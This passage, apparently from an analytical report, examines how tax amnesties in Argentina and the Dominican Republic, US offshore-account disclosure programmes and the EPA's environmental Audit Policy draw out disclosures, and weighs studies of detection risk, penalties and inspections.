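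The sample was 125,450 firms and individuals with known tax debts, randomly divided into five groups of about 25,000. One group received no message. The second received a reminder about the amnesty and how to join. The other three received the reminder with an added paragraph containing either an appeal to help pay for the pandemic, a warning that this was the last chance for a discount, or a statement that failure to pay could lead to prison. The authority's real powers were the same for every group, so any difference between groups came from what the messages led people to notice or believe.

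| Message | Joined the amnesty | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | $1,925 |
| Reminder | +1.0 points | +$19 |
| Reminder and appeal to help | +0.7 points | +$201 |
| Reminder and "last chance" | +1.1 points | +$161 |
| Reminder and prison warning | +1.4 points | +$491 |

Only the prison warning had a statistically significant effect on payments, increasing them by about 25 percent. Recipients also paid $275, or 42 percent, more than others in amounts beyond their known debts, though this estimate is less certain. Gil and colleagues interpret these extra payments as settling debts the authority had not discovered. The warning worked best on large employers, raising participation among the largest fifth of firms from 44.7 percent to more than 50 percent. The messages had no consistent effect on small taxpayers.

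The experiment is good evidence that a threat can bring in money without new inspectors. But the message made the punishment more vivid, not the risk of detection, and it went to people the authority already knew were in debt. The warning also described a real law. The effect on participation was small, and most debtors in every group stayed out, so a frightening message alone is unlikely to explain a change as large as Argentina's.

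Disclosures prompted by mistaken beliefs can still have lasting effects, because they give the tax authority records it lacked. Five years after the 2016 amnesty, Argentines were still declaring over 50 percent more wealth than before it, adjusted for inflation. In 2020 the government imposed a one-off tax on the 12,500 richest residents. By April 2021 about 10,000 had paid, on assets worth around US$80 billion, and the tax authority was auditing the rest. Before the amnesty, a group of similar size had declared US$30 billion.

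### What another amnesty does to the threat

Governments of both left and right had offered five amnesties between 1983, when Argentina returned to democracy, and 2016. An evader who expects another amnesty may do better by hiding until then than by reporting now or hiding forever.

If the next amnesty charges the same penalty as this one, a taxpayer who waits a year saves up to 1.25 percent of the hidden assets in wealth tax, plus any income tax, but risks the full sanction. If that sanction is about 200 percent of the assets, as in the tax agency's advertisement, waiting saves money on average if the chance of detection that year is below about 0.6 percent. Before Argentina had any exchange agreements, the chance of detection for a foreign account may well have been lower than that. *The Occurrence of Tax Amnesties* (Bayer, Oberhofer and Winner, 2014) accordingly models amnesties as the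 result of a strategic game involving many taxpayers, not as isolated events.

The "last chance" message in the Dominican experiment addressed this expectation. It raised participation among larger firms by about 5 percentage points, nearly as much as the threat of prison. Some debtors probably did not believe the message, because the country had already held amnesties in 2001, 2007 and 2012, and this may have weakened its effect. Gil and colleagues found no sign that people who received any of the messages paid less income tax afterwards, but the estimates are imprecise. The amnesty was open to all the groups, so the experiment cannot show whether the amnesty itself encouraged later evasion.

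Argentina's 2016 amnesty succeeded despite two earlier failures, and came within a year of the second. The wealth tax changes that followed may have done more damage than those failures. In December 2018 Macri's government abandoned its plan to abolish the tax, and the next government raised the top rate on foreign assets to 2.25 percent. The effective rate for the richest 0.01 percent rose from 0.25 percent in 2018 to 2 percent in 2019. People who had declared their assets because they expected the tax to disappear were paying much more, on wealth they could no longer easily hide. Some moved their tax residence to Uruguay.

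In July 2024 President Javier Milei's government opened another amnesty. Participants paid nothing on the first US$100,000 they declared. Above that, the rate was 5 percent in the first stage and 10 percent in the second, according to Orbitax. The same law let taxpayers pay five years of wealth tax in advance, at a rate of 0.5 percent for amnesty participants, according to the Argentine business newspaper El Cronista. Paying in advance offers some protection against a repeat of 2019.

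By the end of the second stage, participants had declared US$32.2 billion, according to official figures in El Cronista's *El blanqueo finalizó con más de u$s 32.000 M*. This was just over a quarter of the 2016 total in dollars, even though automatic exchange was now operating. El Cronista also reported that one consultancy had inferred a higher total, more than US$40 billion, from an IMF revenue forecast. The broken promise on the wealth tax may have discouraged people from declaring, but the 2016 amnesty had also left less offshore wealth to declare.

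The 2024 amnesty was largely meant to bring dollars into Argentine banks. About US$22 billion of the total went into special accounts, and Talvi (2025), in *The keys to Argentina's IMF agreement*, credits the scheme with doubling private dollar deposits. Much of this was probably cash, which no foreign bank would have reported, so its owners had little reason to fear detection. But the amnesty let them spend or invest the money openly at little or no cost. A government can evidently attract disclosures this way without strong enforcement, at least when hidden money is inconvenient to hold.

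It is less clear that the tax agency can use the information people disclose well. After the amnesty closed in June 2025, the agency told El Cronista that it had not processed the declarations by province and that doing so would cost too much. Its director said that nobody had invested in its technology for seven years. A former official disagreed and said the provincial breakdown would take a minute.

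A January 2026 law raised the threshold for criminal tax evasion from 1.5 million to 100 million pesos per tax and year, according to the Colegio de Escribanos' *Informe sobre la Ley Nacional 27.799* (2026). Inflation had eroded the old threshold. Baker McKenzie's *Argentina raises tax fines and enhances enforcement* (2026) notes that the law also increased fines and strengthened the tax agency's supervisory powers. But the agency applies the new thresholds to older cases too, according to El Cronista's *Inocencia fiscal*. Evaders below the new limit who had ignored the amnesty therefore escaped the threat of prosecution within months of its closing.

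## The United States: the crackdown on offshore accounts from 2008

In Argentina, nearly everyone who declared hidden money did so through the amnesty. In the United States, most of the people who reported foreign accounts because of the 2009 crackdown stayed out of the official disclosure programme, which imposed heavy penalties. They began to comply and hoped that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, would not ask about earlier years. American records therefore help to distinguish why evaders start complying from why they confess to past evasion.

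*Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2018) traces the crackdown to Bradley Birkenfeld, a former employee of the Swiss bank UBS, who revealed that its staff were helping Americans evade tax through undeclared accounts and shell companies. In July 2008 a federal judge let the IRS issue a John Doe summons, which demanded information about UBS's American customers without first identifying them. UBS settled the criminal case in February 2009 for $780 million, but Swiss law still made it a crime to hand over customer lists. The IRS had asked for details of 52,000 customers, and UBS gave up 4,450 names under an agreement between the American and Swiss governments later that year.

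The IRS used the 4,450 names to frighten many more people. According to *Voluntary disclosure schemes for offshore tax evasion* (Gould and Rablen, 2020), the IRS had UBS warn a wider group of clients that the bank might have handed over their details, and got the Swiss to keep the selection criteria secret until the disclosure programme had closed. A customer who thought all 52,000 customers were equally likely to be on the list would have put the chance at about 9 percent, and the owner of a large account had reason to put it higher.

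The US government also pressed tax havens to cooperate. Between 2008 and 2010 it signed agreements with Switzerland, Luxembourg, Liechtenstein, Malta, Monaco and Panama that let the IRS request bank records. To make a request, the IRS had to name a taxpayer and already have evidence of evasion, so it rarely used the agreements. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which became law in March 2010, pushes foreign banks to report all their American customers' accounts, but the first reports were not due until 2015. In 2009 the IRS had names from one bank and a prospect of getting more.

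### Confess, comply quietly or stay silent

The disclosure programme ran from March to October 2009. Participants avoided criminal prosecution, but they had to pay six years of back taxes with interest, plus penalties of 20 percent of those taxes and 20 percent of the value of the hidden assets. People the IRS was already investigating could not join. Outside the programme, the penalty for wilfully failing to report a foreign account was $100,000 or half the balance, whichever was greater, and the IRS could charge it for each violation.

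The penalty on assets made up most of the bill in the 2009 programme. The median account held about $570,000, the median amount due in tax and interest was about $16,000, and the median penalty was about $108,000, according to government figures cited by Langenmayr (2015) in *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes*.

Consider someone with $1 million in a secret account who owes $50,000 in back taxes. If we leave out interest and assume that the IRS would charge the wilful penalty only once, the owner faces these costs for past evasion:

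| Choice | Certain cost | Cost if the IRS discovers the past evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Join the programme | $260,000 | Nothing more |
| Quiet disclosure | None | $550,000, and possible prosecution |
| Silence | None | $550,000, and possible prosecution |

Joining the programme costs an account owner less on average than staying silent only if the chance of detection is above 47 percent, or above 25 percent if the IRS would charge the wilful penalty for two years. At a 9 percent chance of detection, the owner would break even by joining only if they expected the maximum penalty for all six years. Many participants presumably joined because they also feared prison.

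A quiet discloser starts reporting the account without mentioning earlier years, which removes the danger of being caught in a continuing violation. But the IRS then knows that the account exists and can still investigate how long it has held, say, $1 million. Quiet disclosure is therefore attractive when the IRS seems able to find hidden accounts but too busy to question people who start reporting them. Johannesen and colleagues expect it to appeal to people who think that the IRS has limited resources or larger evaders to pursue. Weak checks on newly reported accounts can therefore keep an official scheme small, even while better detection is bringing evaders into compliance.

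### Most disclosures happened outside the programme

Americans whose foreign accounts total more than $10,000 must report them every year on the FBAR, a form separate from the tax return. Johannesen and colleagues matched these forms with tax returns and records of programme participants. They counted everyone who joined the programme as a new discloser, along with US residents who filed an FBAR after at least three years without filing one.

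About 40,000 taxpayers a year newly disclosed offshore accounts from 2005 to 2008. About 90,000 did so in 2009, of whom about 15,000 joined the programme. If 40,000 would have come forward anyway, the crackdown led to about 50,000 disclosures, about 35,000 of them outside the programme. The value of newly disclosed accounts rose from at most $28 billion a year to $135 billion, which puts the effect of the crackdown at about $100 billion. The published version of the study, Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2020), gives the same totals.

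These estimates compare one year with the years before it, so something else about 2009 could explain the rise. First-time filings hardly changed among US taxpayers living abroad, who need local bank accounts for everyday reasons. The financial crisis affected them too, so it seems a less likely explanation. Among people living in the United States, first-time filings outside the programme rose by 200 percent for those with an account in a tax haven and by 65 percent for the others. Filings for accounts in the Cayman Islands rose from about 300 to about 4,500. The rise was steepest for accounts worth more than $1 million.

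Publicity is harder to rule out as an explanation. In 2009 the IRS told people who had paid all their tax but had never heard of the form to file it late and stay out of the programme, and some of the 35,000 were surely such people. Tax returns suggest that many of the others had been evading tax. Johannesen and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare people who disclosed accounts with taxpayers who had reported the same number of foreign accounts every year from 2006 to 2009. By the year after disclosure, programme participants' reported interest, dividends and capital gains had risen by 112 percent relative to this group. The rise was 63 percent for first-time filers outside the programme, even though only about half of them had filed because of the crackdown.

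People who had already been paying the right tax would have had no reason to report more income after learning about the form. The filers' wages did not change, and most of the extra interest and dividends did not appear in the reports that American banks send the IRS, so that income almost certainly came from foreign accounts.

The crackdown added an estimated $2–4 billion a year to reported capital income and $0.6–1.2 billion a year to tax revenue. The higher figures are based on the assumption that disclosure raised everyone's reported income by the same percentage, which probably exaggerates the effect on the richest. The lower figures are based on the size of the accounts. People outside the programme contributed about $1 billion of the higher revenue estimate of $1.2 billion. The IRS's figure for the 2009 programme, $3.4 billion in back taxes and penalties, excludes this continuing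 revenue from quiet disclosers.

However, most quiet disclosers seem to have paid nothing for earlier years. In 2009, about 7,000 people outside the programme corrected their account reports for earlier years, compared with about 1,000 in a normal year.

People who joined the programme generally had more to fear from enforcement than those whom the crackdown led to file outside it. About 45 percent of participants disclosed a Swiss account, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the outside filers. Almost no participants disclosed an account in the Cayman Islands, which the 2009 crackdown did not target, compared with 10 percent of the outside filers. Participants also had larger accounts, which carried a higher risk of criminal charges. Detection risk probably explains much of this pattern, but Swiss account holders may also have been more deliberate evaders, who would value protection from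 prosecution more even if their risk of being caught were the same.

Johannesen and colleagues cite an estimate that Americans held about $1 trillion offshore at the time, so the crackdown brought roughly a tenth of it into the open. Some of the rest had presumably been declared already, but Johannesen and colleagues think substantial evasion continued. Other studies they cite found that evaders moved money to havens that did not cooperate or hid it behind anonymous shell companies. The IRS had pursued particular banks and still had little chance of finding an account elsewhere.

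### Does the prospect of leniency encourage evasion?

The IRS ran a second programme in 2011 and opened a third in 2012 with no closing date. By 2014 the three programmes had drawn 45,000 disclosures. By then, anyone thinking of hiding money could expect a chance to disclose it later.

Langenmayr models how that expectation affects the decision to evade. Some people in her model would feel guiltier about evading than others, and all of them must decide whether to evade before they know how likely they are to be caught. For example, an informant might later sell their bank's records to the government.

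Suppose the tax is 100, an evader who is caught pays 300, and the chance of detection is equally likely to turn out to be 10 or 40 percent. Without a disclosure scheme, evaders expect to pay 75, which saves them 25. People evade if they would pay less than 25 to avoid the guilt. Now suppose that evaders can come forward once they know the risk and pay only the tax. If the risk is high, they pay 100 and clear their conscience. If it is low, they stay hidden and expect to pay 30. The average payment falls to 65, and they feel guilty only half the time, so everyone who would pay less than 70 to avoid the guilt now evades.

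A penalty for disclosers greatly reduces this effect. In Langenmayr's model, the government sets the penalty by weighing the extra evasion against the cost of investigating evaders itself. If each investigation costs 60 and preparing a disclosure costs nothing, the best penalty in this example is about 40 percent of the tax, and the cutoff rises only from 25 to about 30. If disclosures saved the government no work, its best choice would be a penalty so high that nobody used the scheme.

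Langenmayr surveyed German tax offices to find out whether voluntary disclosures save them work, and received 18 replies. About 60 percent said a disclosure greatly reduced the effort of assessing the tax, while about 16 percent said it increased the effort, mainly because they had to check the facts. From the replies, she estimates that a case takes an average of 6.5 working days after a disclosure and 56 without one.

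Germany also provides evidence that evaders wait to disclose until they hear news that they might be caught. German law had long waived the fine for people who disclosed, and still did when North Rhine-Westphalia paid €2.5 million for its first set of Swiss bank data in February 2010. Germans made 28,329 disclosures that year, about 18,100 more than the average for 2006 to 2009, although Langenmayr had to extrapolate the earlier numbers from two states. She compared revenue from self-reported income with revenue from payroll tax, which employers withhold, and estimated that the additional disclosures brought in about €690 million, or €38,000 each. But because the waiver existed throughout, these figures cannot show whether the waiver led more Germans to evade.

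Langenmayr examines that question in the United States, where the 2009 programme was the first broad one since 1952. She compares Americans' deposits in about a dozen offshore banking centres, including the Cayman Islands, Hong Kong and Singapore, with those of a "synthetic" United States. This is a weighted average of other countries (77 percent Canada, with smaller shares of Austria, Luxembourg and Sweden) whose offshore deposits had moved like America's before 2009. After the programme began, American deposits fell by less than those of the synthetic country, and Langenmayr interprets the gap as additional evasion.

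But the programme coincided with the attack on Swiss secrecy, and Switzerland is not one of the centres in the data. Customers who moved their money from UBS to Singapore would produce the same gap without any new evasion. An earlier draft, Langenmayr (2014), reports in response that Americans' fiduciary deposits in Swiss banks did not change relative to those of other nationalities in 2008 and 2009, but these deposits are only one kind of Swiss holding. Deposit totals also do not show whether the owners pay tax. Many of the Americans who declared Cayman accounts in 2009 may have left the money there. The test is reasonable evidence that Americans kept more money offshore than they otherwise would have, but much weaker evidence that they evaded more tax.

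Gould and Rablen suggest that the extra deposits may have been legal. In their model, the tax authority obtains leaked data on both legal and illegal offshore accounts, and only then offers a disclosure scheme. Investors expect this from the start, yet fewer of them evade tax.

Suppose the data cover 100 accounts, of which 20 are illegal. Checking an account costs 10, and an illegal one yields 40 in tax and fines. Checking them all would cost 1,000 and bring in 800, so the authority does not check them, and evaders know this. Now suppose it offers a scheme and threatens to check everyone who claims to be honest. The 20 evaders confess and pay 800, and checking the other 80 accounts costs 800. The authority breaks even with 20 illegal accounts, whereas without the scheme it would need 25. If it halves both the payment for confessing and the share of accounts it checks, it still breaks even.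 The threat to check is therefore credible at a lower level of evasion, which discourages some people from evading. With British figures, the model predicts that a scheme reduces the proportion of investors who evade offshore by 26.5 percent and raises the proportion who invest there legally by 5.8 percent.

This result depends on strong detection. Gould and Rablen assume that evasion would lose money on average at the maximum fine if the authority checked every account it learned about. If the maximum fine equals the tax, as in their British example, the authority must have a better than even chance of learning about each account. Few UBS customers can have thought the chance was that high before 2008.

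Beer and de Mooij (2023), in *Coming Clean on Your Taxes*, compare a surprise voluntary disclosure scheme with one people expect. In their model, detection improves between two periods, and the government can offer a scheme in the second. If the scheme is a surprise, it cannot affect earlier evasion, and the government raises the most revenue with a low penalty or even a discount on the tax itself. If people expect the scheme, some who would otherwise have paid evade in the first period so they can use it in the second. The government then does best to set terms that attract nobody, unless evasion causes wider harm, for example by making honest taxpayers less willing to pay. In one simulation that includes such harm, 19 percent of people evade in both periods without a scheme. With a scheme, 22 percent evade in the first period and 15 percent in the second.

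A scheme that people expect also can't charge as high a penalty as a surprise one. Suppose the chance of detection rises from 10 to 20 percent and evaders who are caught pay three times the tax. A surprise scheme then attracts at least some evaders at any penalty below 22 percent of the tax. For an expected scheme the limit is 11 percent, because the people who would have felt guiltiest about evading, and would have paid the higher penalty, foresaw the improvement in detection and never evaded.

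All three models imply that a scheme with a penalty will attract evaders only if they face a new threat, because people who preferred evasion to paying the tax will not pay the tax and a penalty if nothing has changed. The models disagree about evasion before the scheme because they treat the authority differently. In Langenmayr's model and in Beer and de Mooij's, the scheme mainly gives evaders a cheaper way to stop evading, while in Gould and Rablen's it makes the authority's threat more credible. Gould and Rablen's assumptions are closer to the 2009 programme, which followed a leak, and Langenmayr's are closer to the open-ended programme of 2012.

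Beer and de Mooij also conclude that a government offering generous terms can relax enforcement, but only slightly. In their simulations of an expected scheme, leniency lowers the best detection rate for the second period by at most about two percentage points, for example from 35 to 33 percent.

### Few disclosures since 2018, and new terms in 2026

The IRS closed the offshore programme in 2018. Since then, people who evaded tax wilfully have had to use its general Voluntary Disclosure Practice, and few have done so. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, counts 161 completed cases between September 2018 and August 2024, or about 27 a year.

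Foreign banks were reporting American customers under FATCA by then, so weak detection is not the obvious explanation. Many evaders had already come forward, and people who could certify that their failure to report was not wilful had a cheaper procedure. Tax lawyers blame the penalties. Mondaq's *IRS Proposes Meaningful Reforms To Criminal Investigation Voluntary Disclosure Practice* describes a charge of 75 percent of the tax for the worst year plus half of the highest account balance. Tax lawyers have an interest in this argument because they have clients to protect, but the arithmetic supports it. The owner of the $1 million account would pay more than $550,000, about as much as if they were caught and given a single wilful penalty. Even an owner who was certain to be caught would then have little reason to confess, except to avoid further penalties and prison.

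In December 2025 the IRS (2025) asked for comments on lighter penalties. Participants who amend their returns would pay a penalty of 20 percent of the tax they owe for each year, plus a yearly penalty for unreported accounts. If the account penalty were $10,000 a year for six years, which the IRS had not confirmed, the same owner would pay about $120,000. Confessing would then be cheaper than staying silent if the chance of detection were above 22 percent. On August 25, 2026, an IRS official said that the new version should open within two months, according to Mondaq's *IRS To Cut Penalties In Overhauled Criminal Voluntary Disclosure Program* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Voluntary Disclosure Update May Fail to Lure Rich Tax Cheats* (2025) doubted that this would be enough. Applicants would still have to describe their wilful evasion in writing.

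The IRS has meanwhile become stricter with people who paid their tax but failed to report an account. On July 1, 2026, it ended a procedure that let them file late without a penalty, as Mondaq's *IRS Quietly Terminates Long-Standing Offshore Compliance Program* explains. They can still ask for relief if they had a good reason for missing the deadline, but they now have to prove it.

Enforcement also weakened for a time. Cohn (2026), in *IRS Criminal Investigation refocuses on priorities*, reports that the IRS's criminal investigation division was drawn into immigration enforcement in 2025 and was returning to its traditional work by June 2026. The Voluntary Disclosure Practice mainly offers protection from prosecution, which is worth less to an evader who thinks investigators are busy with other work.

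The count of 161 cases ends in August 2024, before the diversion of investigators and the proposed penalty cuts, so it cannot show how evaders responded to either change. A rise in disclosures under the new terms would not be conclusive either, because anyone who learned in December 2025 that penalties were likely to fall had good reason to wait.

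## The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy

Unlike the owner of a secret bank account, a firm may not know it has broken an environmental rule until somebody checks. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) reports that Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks to comply at its Texas plants. A disclosure regime for polluters therefore has to persuade firms to look for violations as well as report them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run such a regime, usually known as the Audit Policy, since 1995.

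The policy grew out of a dispute over how to treat firms that report their own violations. In several well-known cases, firms discovered that practices they had thought harmless were producing illegal emissions, told the regulators, and received large fines. Some states responded with laws granting audit privilege, which keeps a firm's audit documents out of court, or immunity from penalties for violations the firm reports. The EPA thought these laws went too far, threatened to withdraw regulatory powers from states that adopted them, and offered narrower protections in its own policy.

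### What the policy forgives

An EPA fine consists of the economic benefit the violator gained by not complying and a penalty for the gravity of the violation. According to the EPA, a firm that meets nine conditions pays none of the gravity penalty. A firm that meets all of them except the first, which requires finding the violation through an audit or a compliance management system, pays a quarter of it. The agency can still collect the economic benefit in both cases. It does not recommend criminal prosecution of firms that meet the conditions and act in good faith, and it does not routinely ask for audit reports.

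The firm must report a violation in writing within 21 days of having good reason to think it may have occurred, and must usually correct it within 60 days of discovery. It must also cooperate with the agency and prevent a recurrence. The policy doesn't cover violations found through monitoring that the law already requires, or those that a regulator was about to find anyway. It also excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent danger, breaches of a court order or settlement, and repeats of a similar violation at the same facility within three years.

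Because the economic benefit stays payable, a firm should not be able to profit by violating a rule on purpose and then confessing. But this also determines which violations are worth reporting. Pfaff and Sanchirico call the full fine F and the gravity share of it x. A firm that reports pays (1 − x)F, and a firm that stays silent pays pF on average, so a risk-neutral firm reports if

p > 1 − x

The chance of detection at which a company is better off reporting depends on how the fine is divided between economic benefit and gravity, not on its total size. GTE, a telephone company, had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. The economic benefit was $52,264 and the gravity part was $2.38 million, or 98 percent of the total. With the gravity part fully waived, GTE was better off reporting if it thought the chance of detection was above about 2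 percent. Had it found the problem outside a systematic audit, it would have owed a quarter of the gravity part, and the threshold would have been about 27 percent. For a violation where the economic benefit makes up half the fine, the threshold is 50 percent even with the full waiver.

In practice the EPA often waived the economic benefit too, or found none worth collecting. Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, found penalty data for 70 percent of the disclosures made from 2001 to 2005, and in 97 percent of those cases the firm paid no penalty. Firms still had to pay for repairs, and disclosure carried other risks. The policy is guidance for officials, not an enforceable promise, and a firm that admits to illegal emissions may give private plaintiffs a reason to sue.

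### Do inspections lead to disclosures?

Two studies of the policy's early years reached opposite conclusions about whether disclosure depended on enforcement. One, *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel 2008), found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently been inspected, faced an enforcement action, or come under narrowly targeted scrutiny. This targeted scrutiny usually began with a letter from the EPA inviting firms in a chosen industry to audit themselves and report what they found, and warning that inspections would follow. A follow-up, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short 2007), quotes a letter urging small steel mills to use the policy "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections".

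Short and Toffel also found that state immunity laws had some effect on self-disclosure, but they found no effect from audit privilege laws. That makes sense if firms respond to the expected penalty, since privilege protects the audit documents but doesn't reduce the fine.

*Corporate self-policing and the environment* (Stretesky 2006) found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased use of the policy. Stretesky compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 chosen at random from those the EPA caught in the same period. The figures below come from his report to the EPA, which funded the work, *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws*. An odds ratio of 1 means that a factor made no difference to whether a company was in the disclosing or the caught group.

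| | Caught | Disclosed | Odds ratio after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections per facility in the previous two years | 0.37 | 0.89 | 1.04 (0.94–1.16) |
| Enforcement actions against the company in the previous two years | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.82 (0.64–1.04) |
| Industry targeted by EPA letters | 7% | 31% | 3.37 (2.02–5.62) |
| Violation of the chemical reporting law | 8% | 58% | 13.64 (8.71–21.35) |

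Companies that disclosed violations had more than twice as many inspections as companies that got caught, but the difference disappeared once Stretesky controlled for company size, type of violation, region and other factors. Large companies probably attract more inspections and also employ the specialists who audit and report.

The control group in this design is a problem because it consists of violators caught by inspectors. If inspections work, they should produce more disclosures, but they also catch more violators, and Stretesky's odds ratio measures only how one changes relative to the other. In a hypothetical example, inspectors rarely visit one group of 1,000 violators and often visit another group of 1,000. In the first group, 10 disclose and inspectors catch 50. In the second, 20 disclose and inspectors catch 100. Frequent inspection has doubled the number of disclosures, but both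 groups have one discloser for every five caught violators, so the odds ratio is 1.

Stretesky counted inspections in the two years before each violation came to light, which should reduce this bias because the count may exclude the visit that exposed the violation. Some bias remains because inspectors are more likely to visit facilities they have visited before. His measure also averages inspections over all of a company's facilities. If a visit mainly alarms the managers of the plant inspected, the average will hide much of the effect at a company with dozens of plants. The study shows fairly well that a company's enforcement history did not predict how a known violation came to light. It provides little evidence on whether inspections persuade violators to disclose violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

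The letters also weaken the case for Stretesky's conclusion that agencies can do little to encourage disclosure. Companies in targeted industries had more than three times the odds of disclosing violations. The odds ratio fell to 1.78, and was no longer statistically significant, when he compared companies only with others in the same industry. But the EPA targeted the letters largely by industry, so that comparison discards most of the variation that could reveal their effect. Small companies responded to the letters more than large ones. Stretesky attributes this to large companies already knowing about the policy. If so, the letters may have worked partly by publicizing the policy and partly as a threat.

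An earlier study with a similar comparison group did find a link. According to Toffel and Short, Stretesky and Gabriel (2005) looked only at Clean Air Act violations and found that companies in industries and regions with many inspections were more likely to disclose than to get caught. This result deserves some weight because the comparison is biased against finding such an effect.

Short and Toffel's finding could overstate how much the threat of enforcement increases disclosure. Inspectors go where they expect to find violations, and facilities with more violations have more to disclose, so inspections and disclosures would rise together even if no manager felt threatened. Managers may also learn from an inspection what the rules require, which would increase disclosure even if they did not fear enforcement.

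*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations because it compares facilities that disclosed violations with all regulated facilities, not only those that got caught. Of the roughly 631,000 facilities it examined that handle hazardous waste, 325 disclosed a violation in 2001. Almost 90 percent of all the facilities had not been inspected in five years. Those that had been were roughly twice as likely to disclose, other things being equal, and disclosure became more common with each additional year in which a facility was inspected. An inspection in 2001 made no significant difference.

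In Stafford's data, a record of violations did not predict disclosure after she adjusted for inspections, facility size and other characteristics. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the targeting objection, which is that inspections and disclosures go together only because inspectors pick out bad facilities. However, past inspections and past violations overlap too much for her to separate them cleanly. Her results suggest that sustained attention over several years matters more than a single recent visit. None of these studies had randomly assigned inspections, but together they make it more likely than not that enforcement has some effect.

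### Mostly paperwork

The EPA promoted the policy by announcing how many firms had used it. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. To study what these organisations were disclosing, Pfaff and Sanchirico coded about 3,400 violations from 137 disclosure cases between 1994 and 1999 and compared them with violations the EPA had found by its usual methods.

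| | Disclosed under the policy | Found by the EPA (administrative cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to report or keep records | 91.5% | 17.7% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 82.3% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction | $5,674 | $17,800 |

The average fine in cases the EPA took to court was far higher, at $527,236. Average fines were also lower for disclosed violations than for administrative ones under every statute except the Clean Air Act, for which only four disclosed violations had usable data on fines.

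Three of the 137 cases dominate these counts, with 1,493 violations between them, and GTE's batteries alone account for 511. But when Pfaff and Sanchirico count only the first violation in each case, the two largest categories of paperwork violation still make up more than 70 percent. Stretesky's figures, which count companies rather than violations, show a similar pattern. Of the companies that disclosed, 58 percent had broken the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires firms to tell the authorities what hazardous chemicals they hold and release.

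Part of this pattern is by design, because the policy excludes violations that cause serious harm. The reporting condition probably explains much of the rest. In Stafford's data, a typical hazardous waste facility had a 1.87 percent chance of an inspection in 2002. If that is also the chance of detection, reporting pays only when gravity makes up more than 98 percent of the fine. Pfaff and Sanchirico knew the economic benefit in seven disclosure cases besides GTE's, and in five of them it was 2 percent of the fine or less. Eight cases are too few to prove the point, and a violation that lasts for years is more likely to be detected. Still, these are the kind of cases one would expect if detection was weak and the agency insisted on recovering the economic benefit.

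Waiving the economic-benefit part of the fine as well, as the EPA usually seems to have done, would not have brought in many serious violations, because correcting a violation can cost more than the expected cost of staying silent. Suppose the fine is $100,000, the EPA waives all of it for firms that report, and the chance of detection is 2 percent. If the violation is a missing form that costs $1,000 to file, the expected cost of silence is 2 percent of the fine and filing cost combined, or about $2,000, so the firm reports. If the violation is an emission that requires $500,000 of new equipment, the expected cost of silence is 2 percent of $600,000, or $12,000, so the firm does not report.

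Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest other explanations. Missing forms may be cheaper to find in an audit than leaks. Disclosing an emission exposes a firm to private lawsuits, while disclosing and correcting a paperwork violation generally does not. Firms may also disclose minor violations to satisfy the regulator and keep inspectors away from more serious ones.

Failures to notify the authorities of chemical hazards under section 302 of the right-to-know law made up 58 percent of the disclosed violations but almost none of those the EPA found itself. This is still consistent with the idea that disclosure depends on detection, because reporting cost firms so little that even a slight risk of being caught would have been enough to prompt it. GTE's disclosure may also have increased that risk for other telephone companies. The EPA had learned from GTE what to look for, and the other companies could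 see this. Soon after GTE settled, ten other telecommunications companies reached agreements covering 1,300 violations at more than 400 facilities.

Paperwork violations can be serious. A fire crew needs to know that a building is full of acid, and Pfaff and Sanchirico acknowledge that a missing report can matter more than a slow leak of a mildly harmful substance. But the policy revealed little about emissions, the main target of the EPA's ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were less serious overall than those the EPA found, and there were fewer of them. The firms disclosed fewer than 4,000 violations of all kinds over the period, while the EPA found more than 20,000.

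### What disclosure buys

Firms may also disclose in the hope of fewer inspections. The EPA has never promised this, and its staff disagree on what a disclosure means. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a firm that reported itself. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes a mistake in one area is probably making mistakes elsewhere.

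Stafford estimated how a disclosure in 2001 changed a facility's chance of an inspection in 2002:

| Typical facility | Without a disclosure | After a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 1.87% | 0.04% |
| No violations found, 1997–2001 | 1.57% | 0.12% |
| At least one violation found, 1997–2001 | 15.33% | 0.08% |

Averaged over all facilities, disclosure reduced the chance of inspection by about four-fifths. On these figures, firms with bad records gain the most. Suppose a facility with a past violation is hiding another that would bring a $500,000 fine if an inspector came. Its expected fine is about $77,000 a year if it discloses nothing and about $400 if it confesses to a missing form. A regulator that accepts minor confessions unchecked and rewards them with fewer inspections therefore gives the worst violators an easy way to hide larger violations.

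However, the estimate is fragile because it depends on only 325 disclosing facilities and assumes that state immunity laws affect inspections only by encouraging disclosure. Stafford repeated the analysis for large producers of waste, but this adds little support because the estimated reduction, though similar, was less certain and the immunity laws no longer predicted disclosure.

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, reached a more reassuring result for facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, using inspection records that run to 2003. Regulators inspected facilities with clean records less often after they disclosed violations, but Toffel and Short found no evidence that regulators did the same for facilities with poor records. If they are right, inspectors were not easily misled by disclosures meant to distract them. The two studies cover different laws and years.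 Toffel and Short follow the policy over a longer period, so their result is probably the better guide to how regulators usually behaved, though hazardous waste inspectors could still have been more trusting in 2002.

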